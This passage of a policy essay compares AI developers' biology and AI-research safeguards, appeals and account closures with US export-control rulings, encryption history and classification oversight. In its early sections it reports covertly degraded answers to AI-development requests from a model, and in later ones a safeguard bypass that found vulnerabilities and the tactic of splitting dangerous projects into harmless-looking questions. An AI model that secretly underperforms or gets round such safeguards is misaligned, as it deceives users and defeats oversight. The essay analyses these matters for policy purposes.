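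Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share a register of excluded users, so that someone banned from one tool cannot move to the next. This would close the gap that lets a refused DNA customer try another manufacturer, but it would also spread mistakes, much as an error on a government watchlist can follow a traveller between airports. At present, a researcher whom OpenAI blocks can turn to Claude or an open-weight model, and several people on the forum say they will. A shared register would largely remove that option, so it would need an appeals process whose decisions apply at every company using the list.

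### Why notice has to come before appeal

Researchers can use these routes only if they know about the block. The users who received degraded answers from Fable 5 about building advanced AI in June 2026 did not know. The only disclosure was in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document (Fortune, 2026). The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers had accused the company of "secret sabotage".

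Anthropic changed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), a blog post that reproduces the company's statements, is the fullest record of its reasoning. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing for its limits. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let the company launch quickly with, it said, very few false positives. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologised. From then on, a flagged request about AI development would switch visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, and software connected to the model would receive a reason for the refusal.

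The explanation is more candid than most corporate apologies, and the argument behind the original decision is somewhat persuasive. But the claim about false positives came from Anthropic alone. Users could not report errors they could not see, so a low number of complaints would not have shown how often the safeguard was wrong.

Silently weakening a response can also damage research in a way that a refusal cannot, because the scientist may rely on the subtly worse analysis instead of looking for another method. In biology, the result could be a failed experiment that the scientist never connects with the safeguard.

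Anthropic's biology safeguards for Fable 5 were visible from launch, although the company considered biology one of the most dangerous subjects. This weakens the case for hiding safeguards on other subjects. If Anthropic could accept the risk of people probing its biology safeguards, it could probably accept the same risk for AI development, as it did two days later.

Users now receive a notice that identifies little more than the type of problem. IntuitionLabs explains that a software developer's blocked request returns a category such as biological harm. Users of the Claude app can also choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching to another model, which suits a researcher who must record which model produced each result. From the category, a virologist can tell that the biology classifier caused the block, but not whether it misclassified the question or correctly applied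 a rule that the virologist would dispute. A reviewer could correct a misclassification without disclosing any confidential rule. To dispute the rule itself, the virologist would need someone who can read it and has the authority to recommend a change.

Trusted access also doesn't let a researcher get a ruling on one particular question in advance, whereas an export-control agency can tell a company how the rules apply to a specific product. The researcher must ask for general permission or reword the question and try again, but repeatedly rewording a blocked biology question may look like an attempt to find the classifier's limits.

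### Accounts closed on suspicion

Concealment was a large part of Anthropic's case against the biologists whose accounts it closed in 2026. McPhillips reports that the company called the people in its five September case studies working scientists and acknowledged that it could not be certain whether they intended harm. One had asked for help with a grant application to study how the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus passes between hosts and escapes immunity. Another, outside the United States, was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do both kinds of research.

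Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic acted on the combination of sensitive research and attempts to hide it. This combination is better evidence of harmful intent than the research topic alone, but it is still ambiguous. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some regions, so a scientist there has no honest way to open an account and might hide their location just to get access. Hiding the purpose of the research is harder to explain innocently, although a scientist tired of false positives might leave out a pathogen's name to get an answer. The Korea Times notes that the report met some scepticism.

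Closing an account harms an innocent researcher more than blocking a request, since it also ends their harmless work. In the first example from the previous section, increasing the loss from a mistaken block from 1 to 50 would raise the threshold from about 0.1% to about 5%. But leaving an account open may also be more dangerous than answering one request, because an account can support a whole project, which a single answer usually cannot. If both losses grew by the same factor, the threshold would stay the same. Anthropic could therefore have been right to close the accounts without proof of intent, but only if it had estimated both losses carefully.

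Through its support site, the company offers an appeal form to users who believe it wrongly suspended or terminated their account. A scientist could use the form to supply a grant number or a letter from a biosafety committee. But the company that closed the account also reviews the appeal, and a scientist in an unsupported region would presumably lose because of their location, even if the research was harmless.

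There are few enough cases for a more careful procedure. According to McPhillips, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use. Employees cannot question every user whose request triggers a classifier, but they could question the users behind these efforts, as DNA companies question customers about flagged orders. Where the danger seemed urgent, Anthropic could suspend the account first and ask afterwards. The questions would alert a malicious user, but so does closing the account. An outside biologist bound to secrecy could then read the answers together with Anthropic's evidence and advise whether to reopen the account.

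## Can export-control rulings give researchers a quick answer, and have the rules kept pace?

American exporters, unlike users of Claude or ChatGPT, can find out before they act whether a rule applies to them. Export-control laws require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign people. An exporter who is unsure whether these laws cover a product can ask for a ruling. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items, and the State Department controls weapons and other military items.

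The control lists are public, so a ruling applies a rule the exporter can already read. That is easier than applying a confidential criterion without revealing it.

### Three kinds of ruling

An exporter can file a classification request to ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) which entry on the Commerce Control List describes an item. One request can normally cover up to six items (15 CFR 748.3). The exporter sends technical specifications and either proposes a classification with reasons or explains what made the item too ambiguous to classify. BIS replies with an entry number, or with "EAR99" if no entry fits. The official deadline is 14 calendar days, according to BIS's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*.

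An advisory opinion can answer a broader question, such as whether a particular foreign customer needs a licence and whether BIS would probably grant it. The exporter describes the item, the people involved and the intended use, and BIS has 30 days to reply. A favourable opinion does not oblige BIS to grant the licence later.

Neither answer settles whether Commerce or another department has jurisdiction over the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) amended its regulations to make this explicit, so an exporter with a classification from Commerce could still find that the State Department considers the item military. To settle the matter, the exporter files a commodity jurisdiction request with the State Department, describing the item's design, history and uses. The State Department consults Commerce and the Defense Department, and its answer determines whose rules apply. Under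 its regulations, the State Department is to give a preliminary response within 10 working days. The 45-day mark for a final answer is not a firm deadline, but an applicant still waiting then may ask for faster handling.

The State Department publishes a list of its determinations, with the product and outcome for each. BIS posts some of its advisory opinions online but does not routinely publish classifications, which often contain a company's technical secrets.

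### Official deadlines and actual waits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives average times for licences but not for classifications or advisory opinions, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the agency meets its respective 14-day and 30-day deadlines. At a meeting with industry in June 2025, BIS official Tim Mooney acknowledged delays in advisory opinions. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025), he said that many of the pending requests concerned advanced computing and took longer because they raised policy questions. Companies therefore seem to wait longest for answers about new technology, where they most need guidance.

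A government shutdown can also stop rulings altogether. FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog* describes one in which BIS put classification requests, encryption reviews and advisory opinions on hold. The shutdown in late 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than either official deadline.

The figures for licences are better, though people disagree about how to interpret them. BIS decided about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, which it calls expeditious because the law allows 90. In July 2026 a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compared the 62 days with 38 in 2023 and blamed the agency's current leadership. But most of that increase came before the current leadership arrived, since the average had already reached 60 days in 2024.

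Average processing times for finished applications also leave out those still pending. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years. Only 30% of the companies it surveyed believed BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56% of respondents reported average waits of more than 180 days. But only 31 exporters gave substantive answers, and companies with a grievance may have been more willing to take part.

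Money alone may not solve the problem. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had added 182 funded positions over 12 years, bringing the total to 585, without a long-term workforce plan. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* proposes using language models to classify products, which would free licensing officers for other work. That would help with routine requests, but the advisory opinions Mooney described were slow because officials had not settled the policy.

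The State Department has left at least one group waiting more than a year for a ruling. In 2013 the department told Defense Distributed, a group that had published plans for 3D-printed guns, to remove the files and request a commodity jurisdiction ruling if it thought the rules did not apply. The group filed its requests that year and was still waiting for an answer when it sued in 2015.

### A laboratory with a foreign colleague

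An American university laboratory that has improved a method for growing a virus on the Commerce Control List might need a licence to teach it to a visiting scientist from Brazil, even if nothing leaves the building. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

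The laboratory's best option is the fundamental research exclusion. Export controls do not cover technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, unless they have accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. If the laboratory plans to publish the method and has accepted no such restrictions, it can teach the visitor immediately without asking the government. The exclusion would not cover a confidential production process that the laboratory had received from a company, or a shipment of the virus itself.

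Now suppose a company paid for the research and can veto publication. The exclusion no longer applies, so the laboratory asks BIS to classify the method. If BIS meets its deadline, the laboratory learns after 14 days that the method is on the list. It then requests an advisory opinion about the Brazilian scientist and learns 30 days later that it needs a licence. If the licence takes the average 62 days, it arrives on day 106. A laboratory that already knew it needed a licence could skip the first two steps.

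If the laboratory had started on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, it would have received the licence around 23 September. By then Anthropic had rewritten its biology rules and released Fable 5.1. A procedure this slow could produce a correct ruling on a model the researcher no longer uses.

Researchers can apply the fundamental research exclusion themselves, so they get a quick answer. But the exclusion depends on whether they intend to publish, regardless of how dangerous the work is, so a method that makes a virus more transmissible could qualify as easily as a harmless one. An AI developer worried about bioweapons would need to add limits before adopting it.

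### Appeals and the courts

A person harmed by a BIS decision can appeal within 45 days, under part 756 of the export regulations, to the Under Secretary who runs BIS. The Under Secretary must give a written decision with reasons but has no fixed deadline, and the original decision remains in force during the appeal unless he grants a stay. This is more than OpenAI's trusted access contract offers, but in both cases the power to reconsider a decision stays with the organisation that made it.

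The courts offer limited help. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers that Congress gave them, but the government can end the case by withdrawing its decision. In 2007 the State Department stopped denying one exporter's licences while the exporter's appeal was pending, and the D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, dismissed the case as moot and cancelled the lower court's judgment. The government likewise argued in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, that Defense Distributed's claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated its gun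 files. An exporter may get relief when a case ends this way, but the case sets no precedent that other companies can rely on.

### Computer thresholds in the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government controlled computer exports by speed. It measured performance in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and required a licence above a published threshold. Chips improved so quickly that a machine could be rare when officials set the limit and an ordinary office server a few years later.

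The following thresholds applied to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. Dates after 1996 are announcement dates.

| Date | Licence threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose about 27-fold in six years, but unevenly. The government left it unchanged for three and a half years, then raised it five times in the next two and a half. Congress added to the delay with a 1997 law that imposed a 180-day wait before an increase in the related threshold for notifying the government about a sale. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, that wait was a third of the doubling time. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

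The audit office criticised both the increases and the system itself. In 1998 it found that the government had relied for the 1996 increase on a Stanford University study that lacked the evidence to show that such computers were impossible to control. It also found that the government had not properly assessed what other countries' armed forces could do with them. In 2000 the auditors called the system ineffective because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers to match the performance of a controlled one. They also criticised the 2002 increase for lacking thorough analysis. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006.

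So the government kept raising the computer threshold long after it had stopped identifying the machines that mattered. A biology classifier that checks requests one at a time could have a similar weakness, because a user might divide a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. But outsiders could see that the computer threshold had changed, and auditors could ask the government to justify each increase. Neither group could do the same for Anthropic's August update without access to the classifier constitution.

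BIS has since written a threshold that adjusts automatically, as part of January 2025 rules that controlled the weights of some advanced AI models. Under a provision still in the text of 15 CFR 748.3, a developer can ask BIS to confirm that its model is exempt because it took less computation to train than a model as capable as the best one already published. As published models improve, the exemption should expand without a new rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rules, so the idea has had no real test. An equivalent for biology would relax a restriction once a freely available model can give the same help. That would keep the criterion current but let the least cautious developer set the limit for everyone.

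### Encryption from 1981 to 2000

Encryption is closer to the AI case because the government wanted to control knowledge as well as products. In the late 1970s university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried that its targets would use them. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system. Researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee could examine disagreements, but researchers would remain free to publish. The computer scientist George Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he considered even voluntary restraints unnecessary and harmful to research.

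The arrangement let the NSA raise concerns but not veto research. It could do little about researchers who did not take part, foreign work, or software that people were already sharing.

The main conflict was over software. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction ruling on an encryption program and an academic paper describing it. The department answered in about two months that he would need a licence to export them. Bernstein asked again in 1993, listing the paper and the parts of the program separately, and got a similar answer. The department said the paper did not need a licence only after he sued in 1995, three years after its first ruling.

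In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in Bernstein's case that the licensing rules for encryption source code violated the right to free speech, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, the process as a whole had no firm time limit, and applicants could not get proper judicial review. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. Commerce relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could now export most retail encryption products after a single technical review, and researchers could post publicly available source code if they notified the government. A court dismissed what remained of Bernstein's case in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the rules against him.

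Bernstein's lawsuit was only one reason for the change. American software companies were also losing sales to foreign competitors, and strong encryption was available worldwide. The government kept some oversight. The Bureau of Industry and Security still requires classification requests for some encryption items, and a coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews them. Export controls adapted to encryption only after the technology had spread and years of commercial pressure and litigation had followed.

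### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter placing both models under export control. Any foreign national now needed a licence to use them, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

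Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China. They take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule.

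The concern was cybersecurity, but biologists lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, switching off Fable 5 removed little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. The government published no assessment that would let outsiders check this. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

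Even Anthropic had little to respond to. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerned the risk that an item would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick had used these grounds to restrict foreign nationals of every country.

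The main legal question was whether using a model over the internet is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. Commerce could argue that AI is different because a foreign company can train its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this doubtful, because people can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version that runs on a computer, and the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. The essay also discusses a theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, which Lutnick's letter did not rely on, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled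 item. If a court accepted this theory, an explanation of how to produce a listed pathogen might need a licence even though the model did not.

The directive reduces the value of advisory opinions. Companies had relied on those three opinions for years, and the department departed from their reasoning in a private letter that took effect immediately.

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Commerce a letter with 12 questions about the directive. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they ask for the technical evaluations, the criteria for lifting the restriction and the name of whoever would decide, and offer to hear classified material in private. Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 in its products, sued over the directive on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's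 *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

An ordinary BIS appeal would have been awkward because the Under Secretary would have had to review a letter signed by his superior. Anthropic negotiated instead. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 but kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He lifted all restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In his letter, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity.

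The episode took 18 days, about as long as a classification request and far less than the average licence. But Anthropic had direct access to senior officials and a product that many organisations wanted back, and a university laboratory would have neither. The negotiations also changed the hazard criteria. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. Outsiders could therefore examine and influence a confidential safeguard quickly, although the public has only Anthropic's summary of what they found.

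In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a congressional hearing that no interagency review preceded the letter and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, so a single laboratory's request could get reviewed by more agencies than an order that shut down two models worldwide. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

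Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the capabilities that concern it and publish a control in a temporary category, so that every developer would know the limit. Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers. The case ended without a ruling on whether access to an AI model is an export. Kessler told the hearing that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share new models with the government voluntarily.

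## Has oversight reduced overclassification in the United States?

Government classification is a closer precedent than export control for an AI developer's biology rules, because officials who handle secrets often work from lists that the public cannot see, while an exporter can read the control list that a ruling applies. People have been checking how United States agencies classify information for about half a century. They have released documents that agencies wanted to keep secret, but nobody can show that they have reduced overclassification as a whole, partly because the government has published no overall count of classification decisions since 2017.

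### Who may classify, and by what guide

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets three levels of classification according to the harm to national security that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only the President, the Vice President and officials with original classification authority may classify information for the first time. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 delegations of this authority in fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

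These officials record their decisions in a security classification guide. For each element of information, the guide should give the level, the reason and the date or event that ends the secrecy. Anyone else with a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information, follows the guide or copies the markings from earlier documents. This is called derivative classification, and it accounts for nearly all classification decisions. Lauren Harper gives the last government-wide figures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. In 2017 agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative for each original.

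A classification guide therefore works much like the classifier constitution behind Claude's biology safeguards. A few people write the rules, and others apply them many times without reconsidering them. An overly broad entry in a guide produces needless secrecy in every document it covers, just as an overly broad rule in the constitution blocks every request that matches it. A detailed guide can also be sensitive in itself, since an adversary could learn from it which facts matter. But inspectors from outside the agency can read a classification guide line by line even if the agency objects, whereas Anthropic chose the people who commented on its constitution.

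### The office that inspects the guides

Those inspectors work for the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a small part of the National Archives. President Carter set up ISOO in 1978. It issues binding directives, and agencies have to cooperate with its inspections. It can also require an agency that has broken the rules to declassify information.

In 2024 the office inspected five agencies and reviewed nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It found eight of the nine deficient. Two did not give the classification level for each element, and three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. One inspected agency had a sound guide, but none of the employees the inspectors interviewed knew it existed.

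The inspectors also examined 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. This figure does not measure overclassification, because the most common fault was a missing list of sources, and a document with a faulty label can still deserve protection. The sample was also unrepresentative of the government, since four of the five agencies mainly used secrets that other agencies had created. The inspectors had trouble finding documents to review, and one agency had reported hundreds of classified documents that turned out to be mostly email replies and forwards. ISOO planned to choose agencies by risk from 2025 and to make its inspections shorter and more frequent.

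When the Information Security Oversight Office found a deficient guide, it told a senior official at the agency and suggested corrections. The office has less influence over the rules themselves. In an earlier letter to the President, its director repeated the previous year's recommendations, which included abolishing the Confidential level. That level still exists, although only four of the 1,661 delegations in 2024 were for it. The National Security Council began a wider review in 2022, but it had not led to a new policy by the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

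ISOO's annual report mentions the office's limited resources but doesn't give its staff size or budget. It says agencies devote the equivalent of 649 full-time employees to inspecting themselves and 1,384 to declassification. ISOO doubts some of the figures that agencies send. They reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and more than $983 million in 2024, and ISOO could not tell whether spending had really changed that much. According to Harper, ISOO stopped publishing government-wide counts of classification decisions because those data were just as poor.

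The fall in delegations of original classification authority looks encouraging but does not necessarily reduce secrecy. Delegations fell by about 30% from 2,362 in 2011, which was then the lowest number on record according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). But some officials never use this authority. Four at one agency had made no decision in nearly 15 years, so removing their authority would not make anything less secret. Original classification decisions also rose between 2015 and 2017. infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016) put the 2015 total at 53,425.

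### Challenges from people with clearances

Someone who challenges a document's classification and loses at the agency can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). CustomsMobile's *Appeals of agency decisions regarding classification challenges under section 1.8* reproduces the regulation. In principle, these challenges are the best-informed check on overclassification, because the challenger has read the document and probably knows the subject.

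Classification challenges were still as rare in 2017 as in 2010. Agencies recorded 721 in 2017, 24% fewer than the year before, according to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). ISOO left the figure out of its next report, and the totals do not show how many challenges succeeded.

In 2024, the panel received only one challenge, from someone with access to information at the NSA. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret. This was a modest success, since precise marking lets people share the portions that aren't secret. Harper suggests paying employees who bring successful challenges and fining the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, which would reverse some of the incentives that now discourage challenges.

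### Appeals from the public

People without a clearance can ask an agency to review a particular document through a procedure called mandatory declassification review. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to ISCAP. The requester can also go straight to ISCAP if the agency has not answered within a year. According to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), agencies rarely answer that quickly, so most requests become eligible for ISCAP review without an internal appeal.

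President Clinton created ISCAP in 1995. Its members represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor, and the CIA can join when the panel considers CIA information. Most of the members therefore come from organisations that produce secrets. Even so, the panel often overrules agencies, and only the President can reverse it. These are the outcomes of the 14 public appeals that it decided in the 2024 fiscal year:

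| Outcome | Documents | Pages in those documents |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified in full | 20 | 140 |
| Declassified in part | 6 | 258 |
| Kept secret | 7 | 38 |

The panel released more than the agency had in 26 of 33 documents, or 79%. It uses its power to overrule agencies, but it is extremely slow. It closed another 44 appeals because they were invalid or the requester had withdrawn them, and it received 34 new ones. Counting the appeals it decided, the backlog fell by 24, to about 1,200. At this rate the panel would need about 50 years to clear it. One of the appeals it decided in 2024 had a case number from 2014 and concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961.

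Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), changed the procedures in August 2026. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), he writes that more than half of the backlog exists because agencies missed their deadlines. The panel can now vote to send such a case back to the agency. Under *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026), an agency that failed to answer a request within a year then gets another year, plus 30 days for notification. The case stays on the panel's docket in the meantime, and panel staff will track the agency's progress, but the notice sets no penalty for missing the second deadline.

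The notice may do more good through its rules on precedent. Agencies must revise their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings, and ISOO's staff will ask agencies to confirm the changes and check the guides during inspections. A decision about one old document could then affect every later document that an official marks under the same entry. If the guide isn't revised, officials can repeat the mistake that the appeal corrected. An AI developer could make the same error by unblocking a virologist's question without changing the rule that blocked it. The government has not yet reported a full year of results under the new procedures.

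### Why the reversal rate does not measure overclassification

The panel sees only documents that somebody chose to contest, and people choose cases they think they can win. Its figures therefore do not show that agencies misclassify 79% of their documents.

Suppose that officials classify 1,000 documents, 100 of them wrongly. Experienced requesters contest 20 of the 100 wrong decisions and 5 of the 900 correct ones. A panel that makes no mistakes will release 20 of the 25 contested documents, a reversal rate of 80%, although the true error rate is 10%. If officials had classified 500 documents wrongly and requesters had contested the same number of wrong and correct decisions, the reversal rate would still be 80%, but the true error rate would be 50%.

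In general, the odds of reversal equal the odds of an error multiplied by a selection factor, which is how many times more likely requesters are to contest a wrong decision than a right one. In the first example, the odds of an error are 1 to 9 and the selection factor is 36, so the odds of reversal are 4 to 1. Outsiders know the reversal rate but not the selection factor, so they cannot calculate the error rate.

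Selection may have a large effect, because the people who appeal are experienced. LLRX found that a small group of researchers dominates the appeals. The age of the documents raises the reversal rate further. The panel asks whether a document still needs protection, so it can release a paper about Laos in 1961 without deciding that the original classification was wrong.

Some of the least justified secrets may also never reach the panel, because people can't request a document they don't know exists. To estimate the true rate of overclassification, reviewers with clearances would have to read a random sample of all classified documents and judge each one without seeing its original marking. ISOO's inspectors come closest to this, since they aim to examine about 1% of the derivatively classified documents at each agency they visit, but they report marking errors and overclassification in a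 single figure. Appeals against an AI classifier's blocks would also be a biased sample, because users who asked something harmless are more likely to complain.

### The estimates and where they come from

Most of the well-known estimates of overclassification come from officials speaking from experience. Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that perhaps half of classification was unnecessary. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought that only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets.

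The three estimates of needless classification range from 50% to 90%, and none is based on a count. Kean had mostly read documents that his commission had requested on one subject, so his sample was selective too. All three sources were well placed to notice a serious problem and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. Their estimates are good evidence that overclassification is common, but they cannot show whether it has grown or shrunk since 2004.

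The bipartisan Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, studied the system more broadly and reported in 1997. Harper writes that the commission found a culture of secrecy so entrenched in the executive branch that only legislation could change it. The commission wanted Congress to allow classification only where there was a demonstrable need. Congress largely ignored the proposal, and executive orders still set most classification rules, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception.

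When the Air Force asked companies for ideas for a new classification system in August 2026, it described high error rates and frequent overclassification in the present one, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The Air Force wants to replace the present system, so it had a reason to describe it unfavourably.

### Advice, inspectors general and presidential orders

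Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board in 2000 to advise the President on secrets of historical interest. The President appoints five of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint four. The board can recommend a release but cannot order one. Congress has allowed it to hire up to 12 staff if money is available, and the board asked for stable, dedicated funding in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). It held eight executive sessions in 2025 but none in October or November, because of the government shutdown.

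The board's campaign for the records of the 9/11 Commission shows how much advice can achieve. The board wrote to the President about them in 2021, and in November 2022 the government released the record of the commission's interview with President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney. The file has an ISCAP case number from 2012, so the board probably shares the credit with someone who requested it a decade earlier. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026), a post on the board's blog, lists five interview records that are still secret, including those of Condoleezza Rice and the former CIA director George Tenet. The board also wants the release of a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received before the attacks, partly because it would help researchers identify other documents to request. The board wrote to President Trump in June 2026, and ISCAP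 is now reviewing the records.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have better access. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required those at agencies with original classification authority to evaluate their agencies' classification practices at least twice by the end of September 2016. It required no evaluations after that, so it did not create a permanent check. Inspectors general can still examine classification in the course of other work. For example, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) recommended that US Central Command review its classification procedures in a report on the use of the Signal messaging app to send military information. But that recommendation concerned marking at one command, and the case arose because officials had protected information too little.

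Some of the largest recent releases came from presidential orders. In January 2025 Trump ordered the full release of the files on President Kennedy's assassination, and the National Archives released tens of thousands of pages in March. JFK Facts' *Congress Releases Report on Status of JFK Assassination Files* (2026) reports that a House task force later found "no evidence" that the latest releases had harmed the United States. The site's editor, Jefferson Morley, helped write the task force's report, and some harm to intelligence work might never become public. Still, the files were about 60 years old, and the CIA had long argued that releasing them would be dangerous. Trump's order opened far more pages than ISCAP reviews in a year, but it depended on his interest in a famous event.

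Agencies are also trying to work faster with AI. By June 2024 the State Department had used AI in reviewing 450,000 diplomatic cables for declassification. In October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a Pentagon trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of tools that the Air Force developed. The first version is due within 180 days. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's only authoritative reference for original classification decisions. The advisory board discussed the project in November, according to *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026). A single reference could end the contradictions between guides, but a mistake in it would affect the whole department at once.

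### A classified threshold for AI models

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers that take part give the government access to a model 30 days before they release it to anyone else. The hazard criterion that determines which models qualify is classified, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets it.

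Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that publishing the test could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives Congress's audit office no role. Even a developer may not learn how the test works if its staff lack clearances.

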